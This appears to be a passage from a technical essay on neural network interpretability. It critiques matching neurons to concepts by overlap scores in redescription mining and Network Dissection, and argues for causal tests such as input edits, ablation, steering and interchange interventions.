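Here the attribute that the model uses has the higher J, but the ranking can easily reverse. If the analyst's copy of the data lacks 30 of the 300 missed payments and the search counts missing values as false, J for missed payments falls to 270/300 = 0.90, and the penalty fee looks like the better explanation. If the table has no column for missed payments, the fee is the best match available.

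The difference also matters for predicting what happens at other branches. Suppose another branch waives most fees for missed payments but charges more people for overdrafts. Each query still covers 300 of 1,000 applicants, but only 150 satisfy both. J for the penalty fee drops to 150/450 = 0.33, while J for missed payments stays at 1. Testing on new applicants from the original branch would not have revealed this weakness.

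An attribute can also strongly affect a model's predictions without matching the label. Suppose a second model accepts large loans with a guarantor and small loans without one, and rejects all others. If half of the 1,000 applicants want a large loan, and half of each group have a guarantor, the model rejects 500 people. "Large loan" covers 250 rejected applicants and 250 accepted ones, so J is 250/750 = 0.33, which is what we would expect from an unrelated query. Yet changing only the size of the loan would change every applicant's label.

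The full rule, "large loan and no guarantor, or small loan and guarantor", has a J of 1. Mihelčić and colleagues mention that their queries can express this kind of either-but-not-both condition, but finding it is harder. An algorithm that builds a tree one test at a time has no basis for choosing either attribute first, because neither separates the labels on its own. ReReMi cannot express the full rule, since it allows each attribute only once per query.

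### A neuron with no effect on the label

A neuron can match an input and a predicted label perfectly and still contribute nothing to the choice between labels. Suppose the last hidden layer of the first loan model has two neurons, n₁ and n₂. Both output 1 for applicants who missed a payment and 0 for everyone else. The output layer computes

reject score = 3n₁ + n₂

accept score = 1 + n₂

and the higher score determines the label. For an applicant who missed a payment, the scores are as follows:

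| Change to the network | Reject score | Accept score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | reject |
| Set n₁ to 0 | 1 | 2 | accept |
| Set n₂ to 0 | 3 | 1 | reject |

Switching off the first neuron changes all 300 rejections, but switching off the second changes no labels because it adds the same amount to both scores. Redescription mining cannot distinguish the two neurons, because their columns in the table are identical. A redescription with three queries, "missed a payment", "n₂ above 0.5" and "predicted label is reject", has a J of 1 and looks like a path from input to output, even though the model's decision does not depend on n₂.

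### What the matches are still good for

Many useful questions don't depend on what information the model uses. An auditor may want to know who gets rejected, and "290 of the 300 people who paid a penalty fee" is a correct answer. If the matching query instead described residents of a neighbourhood or members of an ethnic group, those people would have good reason to care about the rejections whether or not the model used that information.

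A weak match can also rule out a simple explanation. If a bank claims that its model rejects exactly the applicants with low incomes, but the best low-income query has a J of 0.4, the claim is false for this table, provided the income column is accurate. Showing this requires no experiment on the model. Low income could still be one of several factors.

Mihelčić and colleagues suggest that redescriptions of misclassified cases may also point to neurons that need adjusting, or to kinds of data that the training set should include. The exceptions to a redescription are useful too, since they are specific cases that someone can examine.

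The best reason to use the method is that it helps researchers find experiments worth running. Nobody can test every combination of several hundred neurons and every range of activation. A redescription specifies particular neurons, an activation range and a condition on the input, which is enough to predict the effect of changing one of them.

Mihelčić and colleagues often treat a match as the neuron's function. In their example with 12 patients, they write that the functions of three neurons "can be definitely confirmed" from the diagnoses of the 16 people who satisfy either query. But the diagnoses are another column in the same table, so they show which patients the queries select, not what the neurons contribute to a prediction. The preprint includes no experiment that changes an input or an activation and checks how the prediction responds.

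### Neuron labels that use the same score

Researchers who label the neurons of image classifiers have worked on this problem for longer. They usually score a match by intersection over union, which is another name for the Jaccard index. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared each neuron with about 1,200 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as lamps. Annotations mark where each concept appears in the images, so a case is a small area of an image rather than a whole image.

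The neuron's query is fixed and selects the places where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%. The method then looks for the concept whose marked areas overlap most with these places, and counts the neuron as a detector if J is above 0.04. This threshold is much lower than the 0.3 to 0.8 used for redescriptions, but J can be low even when a neuron is highly active only on one concept. If the neuron's query covers 0.5% of the image area and the concept covers 5%, J cannot exceed 0.1.

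For the neurons that people could interpret in one network's top convolutional layer, human raters judged 71% of the labels to be good descriptions of the image areas that most activated the neuron, compared with 91% of labels written by people. These ratings show whether a label fits the images, but not whether the network uses the neuron.

In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 outputs of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that later layers could exactly reverse. The modified network gives the same prediction for every image, but the number of distinct concepts that matched individual units fell by 80%. The researchers concluded that training had aligned some concepts with individual neurons, which supports examining neurons one at a time. But the count of matches evidently depends on how a layer arranges its information, so two networks with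 identical predictions can have very different counts.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced single concepts with logical formulas. According to *CoSy* (2024), the search starts from single concepts, extends them with "and", "or" and "not", and keeps the formulas with the highest overlap at each step. This closely resembles ReReMi, except that only the concept side grows. For text, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives a score equal to J for a redescription whose neuron query is "activation above τ", where τ is a threshold such as 0.

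Many of the image neurons matched coherent concepts, while others matched several unrelated ones. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and found neurons that had learned superficial cues from biases in the dataset. Neurons that matched readable concepts tended to accompany better performance in the image model, but those that matched superficial cues accompanied worse performance in the text model. A readable description with a high J may therefore describe a cue that leads the model to wrong predictions.

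A later version, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), finds a separate formula for each of several activation ranges, much as ExItNeRdoM does with its bins. It also warns that longer formulas can artificially raise the overlap, and it reports other measures alongside overlap. Two of these cover the two directions of the match, like precision and recall in the loan example: the share of the concept's areas where the activation falls in the range, and the share of activations in the range that fall on the concept.

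The search itself adds uncertainty. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) found that, in some settings, 10–40% of the formulas from the usual stepwise search differed from the best possible ones. Some formulas with different meanings also had the same overlap score, and even a better search cannot choose between formulas that tie for the highest score. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) also searches for the formula with the greatest overlap, so its results have the same ambiguity.

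*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the central objection to Network Dissection, which is that the overlap between units' activations and the image regions labeled with a concept does not show whether removing those units would affect how the network handles the concept. The same objection applies to redescriptions of neurons.

### Changing the input

The most direct test of an input query is to change only the attribute it names and run the model again. In a table of applicants or patients, this means editing one column. The share of predicted labels that change measures how much the model depends on that attribute for these cases.

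Editing one column can create impossible cases. A patient with a dementia score of 10 and perfect results on every memory test may be unlike anyone in the training data, and the network's answer may reveal little about how it treats real patients. Taking the new value from a similar patient reduces the problem. Some columns also depend on others by definition. The masking that the land-cover network's developers proposed would have to change the vegetation and water indexes along with near infrared, because both are calculated using it.

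For text and images, a researcher can remove or insert what the query describes. Mu and Andreas used their formulas to make "copy-paste" images, which changed the model's predictions as they had expected from the formulas. This is much better evidence than overlap alone, because the description predicts the result of a new experiment.

The redescription that linked BERT neurons with "aspx" and "target" would be easy to test in the same way, by deleting the leftover link code from business articles and inserting it into sports articles. If the neurons' activations left the listed ranges but the labels stayed the same, the neurons would be responding to the code without determining the label. If neither changed, the neurons would probably be responding to something else.

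*LINE* (2026) applies this approach to automatically labelled neurons in an image classifier. It uses an image-editing model to remove the object named in a neuron's label, tries to preserve the rest of the scene, and checks whether the neuron's activation changes. The paper's examples support several of the labels, but the editing model sometimes leaves part of the object behind or introduces visible faults. When the test fails, it can be hard to tell whether the label is wrong or the edit is faulty. Removing an unrelated object of similar size would help to distinguish the two.

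This experiment tests the connection between the image and the neuron. Whether the neuron affects the label requires a change to the neuron itself.

### Changing the activation

The simplest change is ablation, which usually means setting a neuron's activation to zero. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a test in which researchers separately removed each unit in one layer of a scene classifier and found the four whose removal most damaged its recognition of ski resorts. Network Dissection had matched these units with things commonly seen at ski resorts. Because the researchers chose the units by their effect before looking at the labels, the agreement between the labels and the effect is better evidence than a high overlap would be.

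*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit did little damage to accuracy averaged over all classes, but could do much more damage to accuracy on particular classes. A unit's preference for a class was a reasonably good guide to its importance for that class. A neuron matched with "predicted label is car" should therefore be tested by removing it and measuring accuracy on cars, since averaging over ten or a thousand classes could hide its effect.

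Fischer (2022), in *more than the sum of its parts*, directly tested matches between groups of neurons and classes. He applied ExplaiNN, which looks for one-way rules between layers, to a photograph classifier. For each class, he zeroed the weights connecting it to the neurons named in its rules. As a comparison, he zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights for that class.

Accuracy fell far more, in most cases to zero, when Fischer removed the connections identified by the rules. The network often predicted a closely related class instead, such as "spotted salamander" for a fire salamander. This shows that rules found from activity patterns can identify connections that the network needs to predict correctly.

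The random comparison is fairly easy to beat, though. A connection contributes its weight multiplied by the neuron's activation, so removing the connection has no effect when the neuron is at zero. The rules select neurons that are usually active for the class, while a random selection probably includes many inactive ones. Removing an equal number of the most active neurons for each class would show whether the rules add anything to a simple ranking by activity. The experiment also does not show what the neurons respond to in the image.

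*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents a method that writes a short phrase for each neuron, based on the image areas that activate it most. The researchers used these phrases to find neurons sensitive to text in a classifier whose training images contained misleading text. Deleting those neurons improved the classifier's performance on test images where the text no longer matched the correct class. The neurons they chose from the descriptions therefore had the expected effect, although the researchers caution that the most activating areas do not completely characterize a neuron's function.

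### How much of a neuron's effect one range covers

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much a description of only a neuron's highest activations would leave out. They switched off the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time. For every image in a standard test collection, they averaged the resulting change in accuracy and improvement in loss, a measure of how much probability the network gives to the correct class. They scaled both changes by the network's totals, then added up the sizes of the averaged effects, starting with the images that activated the channel most.

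| Images with the highest activation | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

The 2% of images that activate the channel most account for about five times their share of its effect, but a description of those images alone would leave out almost 90% of that effect. The total includes small changes in loss that don't alter any label, so the result applies less directly to someone who cares only about predicted labels.

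One channel that Oikarinen and Weng examined was highly active for snow and skiing, and moderately active for dog-like animals. A redescription method that searches only the top activations would miss the animals, whereas one that searches the whole range, such as ExItNeRdoM, could report a separate match for each level of activation. Neither match would show how much of the channel's effect on predictions came from activations at that level, but an ablation limited to images at that level could.

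### Testing a range instead of switching the neuron off

Setting an activation to zero is a poor test when the match concerns low activity. Neuron 9 in the dementia network is already close to zero for most patients with symptoms, so zeroing it barely changes it for them. Zeroing it for healthy people is much more informative, because it gives the neuron a value typical of impaired patients. A test on patients with symptoms would have to raise the activation instead.

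A related problem arose in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which studies sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. The researchers matched features by similarity and ignored the sign, since a feature and its opposite are equally good matches. But their first program for increasing a feature assumed the positive direction, so it pushed some features the wrong way. They also compared the effect on the intended target with the average effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means the change affected the target about as much as everything else, as general damage would.

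Redundancy can hide an effect entirely. Suppose the loan model's scores were instead 3n₁ + 3n₂ for "reject" and 1 for "accept". Switching off either neuron alone would leave the reject score at 3 and change no labels, but switching off both would change all 300. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer steering, which adds to a feature instead of removing it. Steering can reveal a feature's contribution even when other features carry the same information, but it may push activations to values that never occur naturally.

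According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary for a behaviour, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context. But steering may bypass the earlier computation that would normally activate the feature. A network could respond strongly to a neuron artificially raised to a value it hardly ever reaches on real inputs.

An interchange intervention avoids some of these artificial values by using activations from real cases. A researcher runs the network on one case but inserts an activation recorded from another, and the explanation must predict how the output will change. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) surveys this technique among others. For neuron 9, the researcher could insert an impaired patient's activation into a healthy person's run and check whether the output moves towards "impaired".

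*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives a test for the claim that a neuron's activation is above some value if and only if a condition holds. If the claim is right, replacing the activation with any other realistic value above the threshold should not affect the network's performance. Redescriptions suit this test because they state exact ranges. The paper takes the test from causal scrubbing, a strict method for testing explanations of a network. In early experiments, one part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than a test that replaced activations with their average.

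For the dementia network, the full test would have two halves:

1. Exchange neuron 9's activations among people inside the range from 0 to 0.485, and separately among those outside it. If only the range matters, few labels should change.
2. Exchange activations between people inside and outside the range. If the network uses this distinction, many labels should change.

Both halves of the test are necessary. The loan model's second neuron would pass the exchange within each group perfectly, but only because changing it never alters a label.

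A stricter version would also test the input query. Oikarinen and Weng replace a neuron's real activation with the one predicted from its description and measure how well the network still works. For neuron 9, a researcher could replace each person's activation with the average for their group, either people with a dementia score from 1 to 10 or everyone else. If the network's labels stayed the same after this replacement but changed when the two averages were swapped, the description would capture much of what the network uses from that neuron. The researcher would only need to recalculate the output layer, since neuron 9 is in the penultimate layer.

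These experiments also need controls. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) passes activations through a sparse autoencoder without editing them, to measure the error that the autoencoder itself introduces. It also measures the effect on the language model's behaviour rather than on the small classifier that the original scores explained. A test on a surrogate shows what the surrogate uses, which may not be what the original model uses, even when fidelity is high. For redescriptions of neurons, a useful control would be to change neurons outside the match by the same amount.

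### Cases where rival queries disagree

Existing predictions can give some evidence of which attribute the model uses, without changing anything. In the loan table, 20 applicants either missed a payment or paid a penalty fee, but not both. The model rejects the ten who only missed a payment and accepts the ten who only paid a fee. If it used the fee instead, all 20 labels would be reversed. These 20 cases are far more informative than the 290 applicants who satisfy both queries.

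Liartis and colleagues' test images of geometric objects provide a real example. In the training data, every class 1 image with a large cube had a large gray cube. Their query described images with a large cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object. The network assigned class 1 to all 83 test images that matched the query and had a large gray cube, but to only 25 of the 572 that matched without one. Because the cube's colour varied in the test images, this is strong evidence that gray affected the network's decisions, not just the cube's shape and size.

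Observed disagreements are harder to interpret when the applicants also differ in other ways. Applicants whose bank waived a fee may have higher incomes than most, and a model's predictions could depend on income instead. Comparing applicants with similar incomes would help, as would creating pairs that differ in only one column.

There may also be too few of these cases, or none. In the dementia data, about 26 people satisfy only one of neuron 9's two queries, and the preprint does not report how the network labeled them. Those labels would show whether the predictions follow the neuron or the dementia score when the two disagree. Even if the predictions mostly followed the neuron, the cause could be other neurons in the same layer that changed with it. To find out, the researchers would need to alter neuron 9 alone.
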